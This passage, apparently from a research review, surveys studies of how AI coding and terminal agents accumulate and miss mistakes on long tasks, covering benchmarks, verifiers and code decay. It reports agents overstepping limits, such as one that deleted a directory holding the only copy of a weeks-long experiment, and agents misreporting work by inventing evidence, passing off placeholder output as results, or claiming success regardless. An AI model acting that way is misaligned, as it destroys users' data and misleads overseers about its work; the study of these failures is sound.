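In fact, 54% of the software runs and 55% of the terminal runs had no marked mistake. Part of the gap arises because runs differ in length, and short runs more often have no marked mistakes. But the gap on terminal tasks is large, which suggests that mistakes are concentrated in some runs while others have a much lower error rate. GPT-5's repeated runs of METR's tasks also suggested this.

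This concentration also means that we can't read the ratios as the effect of one mistake on the next. Suppose that 95% of all steps belong to easy runs, where the agent errs 1% of the time, and 5% belong to very hard runs, where it errs 40% of the time. Suppose also that no step affects the next. A wrong step would still mean that the run is probably hard. Across all the runs, 27% of steps after a wrong step would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of steps after a right one, a twelvefold difference.

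The way annotators label steps may add to the clustering of mistakes. An annotator who traces a failure backwards through a chain of steps will tend to mark neighbouring steps as wrong because they are part of that chain.

Some mistakes surely do cause later ones. An agent that has broken a file will get errors from the next command that uses it. Self-conditioning, which appeared when errors were planted in the running-sum task, may also play a part. To measure this effect, researchers could save the state of a run just before a mistake, continue it many times with the mistake and many times with a correct step in its place, and compare the error rates that follow. Both sets of runs would share the same task and earlier history, so difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

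Most streaks of wrong steps are short, judging by the same figures. If the chance of another error depended only on the step before, a streak would last an average of 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 on terminal tasks. The agent usually returns to sensible steps quickly, but a sensible step doesn't necessarily undo the damage. For example, an agent that has edited the wrong tax function might next write tidy documentation for it, which would be a sensible step by itself.

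### Fresh faults, inherited faults and silent endings

Rahman and colleagues call a fresh mistake a root fault and a mistake that follows from an earlier one a cascade. In a travel-planning run in LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded the nightly price of some lodgings as the total for two nights. Later agents in the same system carried the wrong figure into the itinerary and the budget. A check then corrected an error in the cost of food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. The misread price is the root fault, and every later total that relies on it is a cascade. Repeated checks missed the lodging error because they compared the plan with a record that was already wrong.

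Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,967 mistakes this way. The model read each run with the annotators' labels, then assigned each mistake to a family, such as planning or action, and classed it as a root fault or a cascade. A second model agreed with it moderately well, with a kappa of 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on root fault versus cascade. Kappa was only 0.30 on the finest categories, so figures for individual types of mistake deserve little weight.

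Action faults, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning faults made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Only about a third of action faults were root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning faults. A developer who works from a list of an agent's most frequent errors may therefore try to fix the wrong problem. If an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then issues six commands that fail, better command syntax won't help.

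Memory faults, such as losing earlier information, accounted for only 1.2% of mistakes. That is surprisingly low given how much a cluttered history hurt web agents. But these runs average about 30 steps, and the model labelling them may mark a command as faulty without detecting that the agent had lost track of an earlier result.

Root faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last third. We would expect this if early mistakes keep causing later ones, but part of the fall follows from the definitions, because the first mistake in a run can't be a cascade and so raises the early share of root faults. The falling share doesn't mean that agents make fewer new mistakes near the end, since the total number of mistakes rose from each third to the next. If an agent made 100 mistakes in the first third and 150 in the last, the percentages would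 imply about 58 root faults in each.

The kinds of mistake also changed over a run. Faults with tools and the environment, such as a missing dependency, fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last. Faults in checking the work and in ending the task appeared almost entirely in the last third, where they made up about 4% and 6% of mistakes. For example, an agent might test the wrong thing, misread a test result, or declare the task finished when work remains. These faults are few, but they matter because no later step can correct them.

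A failed run can also end without any visible error. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if annotators labelled the run's last step as right, and they report that 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs were silent (one of their charts gives 83.5%). That figure includes all the failures with no marked mistake, which are silent by definition. The paper's percentages imply that about 72% of the failed runs with a marked mistake also end on a right step (about 41% for software tasks and 78% for terminal tasks).

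A terminal run with a mistake contains about 7.5 wrong steps out of roughly 35, so a step picked at random from it would look right nearly 80% of the time, about as often as the last step does. The last step is therefore weak evidence about the whole run, and anyone who checks an agent's work by looking only at its final action will miss most failures.

A run can pass its final test and still cause serious damage, so recovery measured by that test doesn't mean the agent repaired everything it broke. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted the largest directory it could find, and finished successfully. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. An audit of all the runs, again by language model, flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in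 97%. The annotators had labelled 54% of these steps as right. Irreversible destruction was rare among successful runs, occurring in between 3 and 14 of them, depending on which model did the judging.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A repository has tests, so a failing test can reveal an error that the agent's own reasoning missed, and a passing test then confirms the repair. On many terminal tasks, an error message may show that something failed, but the agent gets no signal when its fix has worked.

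This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. The terminal tasks were harder even for agents that made no marked mistake, so some of the difference in recovery must come from task difficulty. A better test would have agents attempt the same repairs with and without access to the repository's tests.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either field. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. (These rates differ slightly from the overall 72%.) On terminal tasks, agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Combining the fields would wrongly suggest that noticing does harm, because agents notice most often on terminal tasks, where they rarely recover anyway. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that the main difficulty is agents' failure to notice their own errors.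 When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

Giving an agent more steps doesn't solve the problem either. In *CodeTracer*, GPT-5 solved 39% of tasks with a limit of 10 steps and 47% with 40, but did no better with limits of 150 or more. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 38% at 40 steps to 42% at 100 and then stopped improving, although its average token use grew from about 490,000 at the 40-step limit to almost 890,000 at the highest limits. The annotators often found that an agent had settled on a wrong explanation early and spent the extra steps going back over what it had already explored. On tasks that none of the five models could solve, agents tended to invent evidence, present placeholder output as a real result, or stop.

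### Can another model find the mistake?

If agents can't reliably catch their own mistakes, a separate verifier might. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on TRAVERSE, which contains 1,423 runs and more than 44,000 labelled steps. Each model read a whole run and named the first wrong step, or reported that there was none. The table gives results for runs that contained a mistake.

| Model | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 steps |
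|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

The models often came close without finding the exact step. On the much shorter science runs, the best model reached 63%, which fits the idea that length makes the search harder, though the tasks also differed. Qi and colleagues got similar results on software runs averaging 120 steps, where no model found the critical error more than 17.4% of the time when simply asked. In LongRCA Bench, the best existing method found the decisive step in 13.2% of runs, and the researchers' own method found it in 24.1%. Their method retrieves the suspicious steps, then compares each with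 the instructions that led to it to work out whether the error started there or earlier. People labelling those runs independently also disagreed often, so a low score partly reflects how unclear the right answer can be.

Judging whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but each model tended towards one kind of error. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two-thirds of the faulty ones. A developer using either to filter an agent's work would get too many false alarms from GPT-5.5 or too many missed failures from Claude Opus 4.6.

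Rahman and colleagues then trained a small verifier called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. It first learned from written analyses that explained the correct label of every step, then practised on its own analyses through reinforcement learning. The reward for that practice had to deal with an imbalance, because more than 90% of the steps are right. A verifier that labels everything as right would be correct most of the time and useless. For runs with a mistake, the researchers therefore used

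step score = (share of right steps labelled right) × (share of wrong steps labelled wrong)

A verifier that approves every step scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it 0.5. The full reward weighted this score at 70% and a correct verdict on the whole run at 30%. The second part lets the verifier start learning before it can identify any wrong steps.

On runs held back from training, Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger general models. The researchers also used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen runs succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to choose and 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing with Scout gave 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for Opus 4.6 and 76.8%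 for the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On science tasks, which Scout had never trained on, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

The Terminal-Bench gain is seven or eight of its 89 tasks, and most of Scout's training runs also came from terminal tasks. The method needs about five complete runs per task and can help only where at least one of them succeeds. Above all, choosing the best finished run requires judging each run well as a whole, but not locating a mistake within it. The result shows that a small trained verifier is useful, but not that an agent could stop at the first mistake, go back and carry on correctly.

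Qi and colleagues came closer to testing that. They turned the diagnosis of each failed run into advice and had the agent try the same task again, which improved success by 10.8% on average. The agent still started from the beginning, so they didn't test repairing a run partway through.

### Short-sighted first moves

If many failures begin with faulty reasoning or planning, an agent might do better by examining the consequences of a step before taking it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not the HORIZON team, tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They used questions whose answers lie a few links away in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which actor appeared in which film. At each step the agent chose a link to follow. The researchers gave it a section of the network guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so a missing fact couldn't cause a failure.

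They compared several ways of choosing links. The simplest takes the link that looks most relevant to the question at that step. Beam search keeps the top eight partial paths but still ranks them by how relevant each link seemed. Lookahead follows each link two steps ahead before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, looks three steps ahead, has a language model score each imagined path as a whole, and uses those scores to revise its rating of the first move. It then makes only that move and plans again.

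To see how the methods differed, the researchers identified traps, which were first moves that looked among the best but led away from the answer or made the path to it much longer. Every question also had a safe first move.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
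| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search chose more traps than the simplest method, because considering more options doesn't help if the agent still judges them by first appearances. The differences in performance disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start with a correct move, and all the methods failed when forced to start with a trap. This is better evidence of cause than the labelled runs provide, since the researchers changed only the first move and kept everything else the same. But they designed the traps to be bad moves, and some made the answer impossible to reach, so the result doesn't show that ordinary first mistakes are equally hard to undo.

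Judging one step at a time can go badly wrong. Suppose move A looks better than move B, but A leads to a reward of 0 and B to a reward of 100. An agent that goes by appearances chooses A and misses the 100, and since that reward could be any number, the loss has no upper limit. Beam search, which keeps several of the best-looking options, fails in the same way if enough dead ends look better than B. Looking one step further would reveal the rewards and lead the agent to choose B.

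Lookahead has a limit of its own, because an important consequence may lie just beyond it. For a task of H steps and an agent that looks k steps ahead, Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the agent can miss at least

(largest reward for one step) × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down

On a 100-step task, an agent that looks three steps ahead could miss 24 such rewards. The researchers constructed this worst case for the proof, but it shows that a fixed lookahead may become less adequate as tasks get longer.

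FLARE also helped in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through written commands. With GPT-4o mini, it completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for the standard ReAct loop. However, an agent trained through reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task on a test of 200. That agent did just as well without searching through possible futures, although the paper argues that step-by-step reasoning can't replace explicit planning.

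The knowledge-graph questions are also short, mostly one to four links long, and the models are older ones such as LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an early choice can ruin a task than of what happens in tasks with hundreds of steps. It also gave agents a reliable way to find out what a move would lead to, which they often lack. A coding agent can try an edit in a copy of the repository and run the tests, but it can't send an email to see what happens and then take it back. Even a perfect simulation of the next few steps won't reveal that a design choice that passes every test will make the program harder to extend later.

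## SlopCodeBench: programs that agents must keep extending

An agent's code can pass its tests and still be hard to build on. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs in stages, each starting from the agent's own earlier code. The agents succeeded much less often at the last stage than at the first, and their code became more tangled and repetitive. But tangled code was a poor predictor of the next failure. Other researchers have since run the same later tasks starting from an agent's code and from human developers' code, and their results suggest that unfixed early mistakes cause most of the harm to later work.

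### Integration risk

Integration risk arises because features that work alone can still clash. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks for discount codes and later for gift cards, and each feature passes its own tests. A customer who uses both then pays the wrong tax, because the program treats the gift card as a second discount and lowers the taxable price. Programmers call this a feature interaction. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), unexpected behaviour usually appears when a team combines components it designed and tested separately, often because no specification covered the combination.

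A program with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might clash, so the tenth part adds 9 new pairs and the hundredth adds 99. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of clashing, then

chance of no clash = 0.999^(n(n−1)/2)

This gives 96% for 10 parts, 29% for 50 and 0.7% for 100. The last is far below the 37% chance of getting 100 separate steps right at 99% accuracy per step. Counting only pairs is a reasonable simplification, since *Does Link Prediction Help Detect Feature Interactions in Software Product Lines (SPLs)?* (2020) cites several studies in which most interactions involved just two features.

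The formula assumes the worst case, in which every part can affect every other. Good programmers divide a program so that most parts can't interfere with one another. If each part can affect only three others, the number of risky pairs grows in proportion to the number of parts. Integration risk therefore depends heavily on design, and an agent makes many design decisions before it knows what it will have to add.

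### A program built in stages

SlopCodeBench, first published in March 2026 and revised since, consists of 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do when someone runs it, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

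One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a text pattern) |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Search for code with a given structure |
| 4 | Add more precise selection rules and automatic fixes |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

The first specification mentions only Python, so an agent may write Python's file extension and rules into the search function. At the second checkpoint, it must support two more languages (C++ alone has six file extensions) and rules that apply to only some languages. It can rewrite the function or add a branch for each language. If it adds branches, it faces the same choice at the fifth checkpoint, which adds three more languages. By then, structural search and automatic fixes may depend on those branches too. An agent that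 kept its language rules in one place would mostly need to add entries there.

The third checkpoint requires a different kind of change, because a pattern such as "$X == $X" has to find any comparison of something with itself, whether that is one variable or a long expression. A regular expression treats code as a string of characters, so the agent now needs a way to parse all three languages. In one solution, most of the decisions ended up in a single 117-line function with a branch for each kind of rule.

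### Three measures of success

Orlanski and colleagues measure success in three ways. Core success requires passing the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example. Isolated success requires passing every test written for the current checkpoint, including hidden edge cases and error handling. Strict success also requires passing all tests from earlier checkpoints. The table also includes newer models from the leaderboard on the *SlopCode Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark.

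| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the best strict result of the 15 models in the paper. Its percentages correspond to 131, 55 and 29 of the 196 checkpoints. So at 26 checkpoints (55 minus 29), its program met every new requirement but failed at least one test from an earlier stage. The new code may have broken an earlier feature, or that feature may never have worked. GPT-6 Astra achieved strict success at 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5.

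No agent in the paper passed every checkpoint of any problem. If an agent had an independent 28.1% chance of passing each checkpoint's own tests, it would complete a five-checkpoint problem 0.2% of the time, and it would complete an average of 0.13 problems out of the 36. Zero would therefore be the most likely result even if the agent's accuracy never declined.

The change from the first checkpoint to the last is better evidence of decline. Averaged over the models, core success fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Isolated success fell from about 26% to 7%, based on the paper's ratios between core and isolated success. The pass rate for error handling fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, but the pass rate for hidden tests of ordinary behaviour fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold, although agents were changing a much smaller share of their code by then. They probably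 spent more of their effort reading existing code.

### Erosion and verbosity

Tests show whether a program works, but not how hard it will be to change. Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of decay in the code itself. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as "if this file is in Python". Each function gets a mass:

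mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the search tool has three functions, and the agent adds support for new languages by putting more branches in the one that finds matches:

| Function | Before: complexity, lines | Mass | After: complexity, lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 4, 16 | 16 | 4, 16 | 16 |
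| Print results | 6, 25 | 30 | 6, 25 | 30 |
| Find matches | 9, 36 | 54 | 15, 64 | 120 |
| Total | | 100 | | 166 |

Erosion rises from 0 to 120/166, or 72%. If the agent had put the language rules in a new function with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, the total mass would be 130 and erosion would still be 0. The example also shows that a small program's score can jump after one edit, a weakness of the measure, because none of a function's mass counts toward erosion at a complexity of 10 and all of it counts at 11.

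Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules for detecting wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A program's verbosity is the share of its lines that are wasteful or duplicated, with lines that are both counted once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 40%.

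Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read command-line options with Python's standard tool, but the last handled seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each. The agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

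For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. The human repositories averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while the agents' code averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Erosion also rose five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did between sampled commits in a typical human repository.

The gap between agent and human code is large and hardly depends on how popular the human repositories are. The difference in how fast they get worse is harder to interpret, because each agent checkpoint adds a feature to a small, new program, while some of the human projects have up to two million lines, so a single change barely changes the average. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough history to judge, not far below the agents' 75.5%, though erosion rose in only 53% of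 them. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems.

Instructions can make the code cleaner, but they usually don't stop it from getting worse as the agent extends it. The researchers gave three GPT models a prompt that warned against habits such as deep nesting, needless checks and functions that do everything. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict success also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code usually started out better and then got worse at about the same rate as without the prompt, though GPT-5.4's code improved over the run. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, also produced cleaner code and fewer strict successes.

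Newer models may need less prompting, at least to limit verbosity. GPT-6 Astra's best run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard had a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average, and an erosion of 0.56. The leaderboard mixes runs with different prompts, so the instructions may partly explain these results.

Messy code barely predicted failure. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018. Erosion was weakly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to size made little difference. Eroded code may still burden the people who maintain it, but these figures don't support the idea that it caused the agents' success to fall.

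### What a fresh start rules out

Each checkpoint begins a new conversation, so the decline from one checkpoint to the next can't come from old search results, failed commands or abandoned plans in earlier ones. The cluttered histories that hurt web agents are therefore at most part of the reason agents fail on long tasks.

Even when an agent starts afresh, the program keeps getting longer, so the agent may have to read more within a single checkpoint. Its old mistakes are still in the code, where it can copy them. It has also lost the earlier specifications along with the clutter. For example, the search tool's first specification says to skip any file the tool can't decode. An agent rewriting the file reader at the fifth checkpoint has to work that rule out from the code, and it could easily delete the line that enforces it.

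Keeping the conversation doesn't solve the problem either. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended features in existing repositories over two to ten stages, keeping a single conversation throughout. Their success rate on a stage's new requirements was only about 5 or 6 percentage points lower when the harness had compacted the context, but 47.6 points lower when the agent had failed the previous stage.

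### Are later requirements simply harder?

The hidden tests explain why agents score low better than they explain why scores fall as a program grows. An agent may fail a hidden test because it couldn't guess an edge case that the specification left out, but the tests are hidden at the first checkpoint too. Core success fell by 29 points, even though it depends only on behaviour that the specification states or shows.

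A better objection is that strict success would decline even if the agent did equally good work at every stage. One missed edge case at the first checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail until the agent repairs it, and nobody tells the agent that it needs repairing. Core and isolated success avoid most of this problem because they leave out the earlier tests, but both still fell sharply.

Later requirements in SlopCodeBench may be more difficult, which is the hardest objection to answer from the benchmark alone. For example, matching the structure of code is harder than matching text, whoever wrote the existing program. Because each agent always extends its own code, the benchmark can't separate the effect of harder requirements from the effect of worse existing code.

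Some other benchmarks compare agents that start from correct code with agents that continue from their own. In *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent that did best on single rounds scored 78.9 when it started from a correct reference program and 44.0 when it had to keep working on its own code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 80% on isolated tasks and at most 38% when agents worked through a repository's development continuously. Bad code alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. EvoCode-Bench, for example, stops a run after a failed round, so the agent loses every later round as well.

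Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. For the second and third changes, they ran each agent twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from the code the agent had produced so far. Both runs used the same task, model and hidden tests, and each began with a new conversation. Five coding systems with two models gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

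Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs began with the same code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better. They did 4.0 points worse on the second change and 7.2 points worse on the third. So part of the decline doesn't come from harder tasks.

Task difficulty still mattered more. When they started from the developers' code, the agents solved an average of about 39% of the second tasks and 52% of the third, because the third tasks were easier. If a benchmark's tasks got harder by the same amount, scores would drop 13 points without any decay.

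The paper then distinguishes poorly written code from code that already fails tests. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed a test from an earlier change. Agents almost never fixed these failures, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with all tests passing. Agents in those runs were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself. For example, one agent split its input into lines incorrectly in the first change. It completed the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

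In the other 32% of the pairs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and was about as good a starting point as the human developers' code. Agents met both the new requirement and the old ones 56.6% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers'.

This agrees with the near-zero correlation between erosion and later success, but it doesn't prove that design never matters. In Pan and colleagues' test, the typical change was 17 lines in one file, and the agents built on at most two of their own earlier changes in a program that people had designed. A poor structure has far more room to cause trouble over eight checkpoints in a program that an agent designed from scratch.

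### Inherited mistakes and new breakages

FeatureArc, which uses larger changes and more recent models, shows how an early mistake spreads. Across its 73 tasks, agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but delivered a complete working feature only 28.5% of the time. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed the first stage 83.6% of the time and delivered a complete working feature 49.3% of the time. Agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared different agents at the same stage of the same task, so harder tasks explain little of it. However, the agents that had passed the previous stage were probably stronger on average, which may explain part of the gap.

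Three language models read the runs and traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. A human reviewer checked a sample of these labels and agreed with all of them. When every earlier stage had passed, agents passed the next one 67% to 78% of the time, with no downward trend. The rate held steady partly because runs that get far without a failure tend to be on easier tasks.

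Multiplying the success rates of the stages predicts the results for short features well. With 62.7% success at the first stage and 70.1% at each later one, agents should complete 44% of two-stage features, and they completed 44.4%. The formula works here because agents rarely recovered from a failed stage. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature. For features with five or more stages, the formula predicts between 3% and 15%, depending on the number of stages, but agents completed 1.5%. Among runs with no failed stage so far, the success rate didn't fall from one stage to the next, so the longer features were probably harder from the start.

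In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. When they did notice, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases. Their own tests indicated little about whether the code met the new requirements. The code met them in 52.7% of the stages that ended with those tests passing and in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. When a test failed, agents usually blamed something unrelated or a fault that had been there before, but they had run the same test on the original code to check in only 7% of those cases.

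Agents usually fail to fix their mistakes even when told which requirements they missed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told 12 models which stated requirements their code had failed to meet. The strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models, only 15.4% of failed stages were fixed within two corrective revisions. Some repairs were incomplete, and others broke something else.

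Regressions, where new work breaks something that used to work, are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. In FeatureArc, 7.3% of the runs that met each stage's new requirements at the time still ended with a feature that failed. Pan and colleagues' data imply a much higher rate. Agents started from developers' code that passed every earlier test and solved about 46% of the later tasks, but only 33.6% without breaking an earlier test, so roughly a quarter of their otherwise successful changes caused a regression.

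The results probably differ partly because the agents in FeatureArc could look back at the earlier requirements in their conversation, while those in Pan and colleagues' test had never seen them. FeatureArc's figure also covers only runs that had gone well so far. Deng and colleagues, who measured whole repositories, found that agents kept adding working features at a steady pace, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents could fix them until development stalled.

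*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models integrate new features with existing ones. Fourteen models built 32 web applications over ten requests each, and an automated browser ran five tests after each later request. Three tests covered the new feature, one repeated an earlier test, and one used the new feature together with an older one it depended on. Models scored lowest on the tests that combined features, and they did worse on later requests that depended on more earlier features or on a longer chain of them.

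Integration risk would produce this result, but so would ordinary errors. If two features each work 80% of the time, independently, both will work only 64% of the time, so a test that needs both will fail more often than a test of either one, even if the features never interfere with each other. To isolate integration risk, researchers would have to count only the cases where both features pass their own tests but fail together.

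## Patches and papers that pass checks but fail review

Agents can often produce work that neither they nor their tests can reliably judge. Maintainers of three software projects would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. In two six-day research projects, agents solved the engineering problems but wrote papers that experts rejected. Checking matters more on longer tasks because there are more mistakes to miss. But finding a fault doesn't guarantee that an agent will fix it. AI reviewers gave the research agents much of the experts' criticism in advance, and the agents still didn't change course.

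### Why checks miss mistakes

A test compares what a program does with an expected result, so it covers only the cases its writer thought of. This is how the web shop's tests could miss one country's tax. A patch that passes every test may also slow down the checkout, or duplicate an existing tax rule, so that someone later updates one copy and forgets the other. Another test would catch the wrong tax, but it's much harder to write one that detects code the next programmer will misunderstand.

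Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that let an incomplete fix pass, while others have tests that reject a working fix because it doesn't match a detail the instructions never mentioned. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best models must now be passing some of the broken tasks.

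When an agent writes its own tests, a misunderstanding may affect both the code and the tests. If the agent misunderstands a shop's pricing rules and calculates tax before subtracting a discount, its test will probably check for the same wrong amount.

Agents also get clearer feedback on some mistakes than on others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in a company's business software. A wrong field name immediately produced an error message, but the software accepted choices that broke company policy. In one case, the agent assumed without evidence that damaged LED boards had to go in a fridge, and wrote working code based on that rule. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right.

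Long tasks make this worse because feedback on the largest decisions comes late. An agent can test a ten-line function within a minute of writing it, but a poor choice about how to store orders may cause no trouble until the owner asks for a refund feature months later, when many other features depend on that choice.

### The generation–verification gap

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules, even if they couldn't have solved it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a language model can gain from this difference. The model answers each question many times and then judges its own answers. The generation–verification gap is the improvement from keeping only the answers it approves:

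gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 60 out of 100 answers are right, and the model approves 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 approved answers are right, or 82%, and the gap is 22 points. If it also approved 36 of the 40 wrong answers, only 54 of 90 would be right. That is 60%, the same as before, so the gap would be zero. (The full definition also allows scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and a different model as the judge.)

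The name "generation–verification gap" is confusing because a large gap is good. It means that the model's checking improves on its first attempt. An agent with the verification gap discussed in earlier sections would have a generation–verification gap close to zero.

The gap depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and checking changed this by less than one point. That makes sense, because a model needs the same knowledge to recognise the right answer as to give it. On small sudoku puzzles, checking raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller models gained almost nothing, although checking a sudoku needs only a few simple rules. So a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

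Song and colleagues also found that the gain shrank when the model producing the answers got better but the judge stayed the same. They attribute this to the better model's errors being harder to detect. When they repeatedly trained models on the models' own approved answers, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds.

### How well models judge their own work

These experiments used older models without the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gain for 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers that they or a related model had written.

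One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families. A model that misses an error in this first check is likely to miss it in a second one.

A model may also be especially likely to accept its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being more persuasive, all six were more likely to approve their own wrong answers than other models'. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested leading models on difficult mathematics, found a less regular pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble spotting errors in its own solutions,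 but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's.

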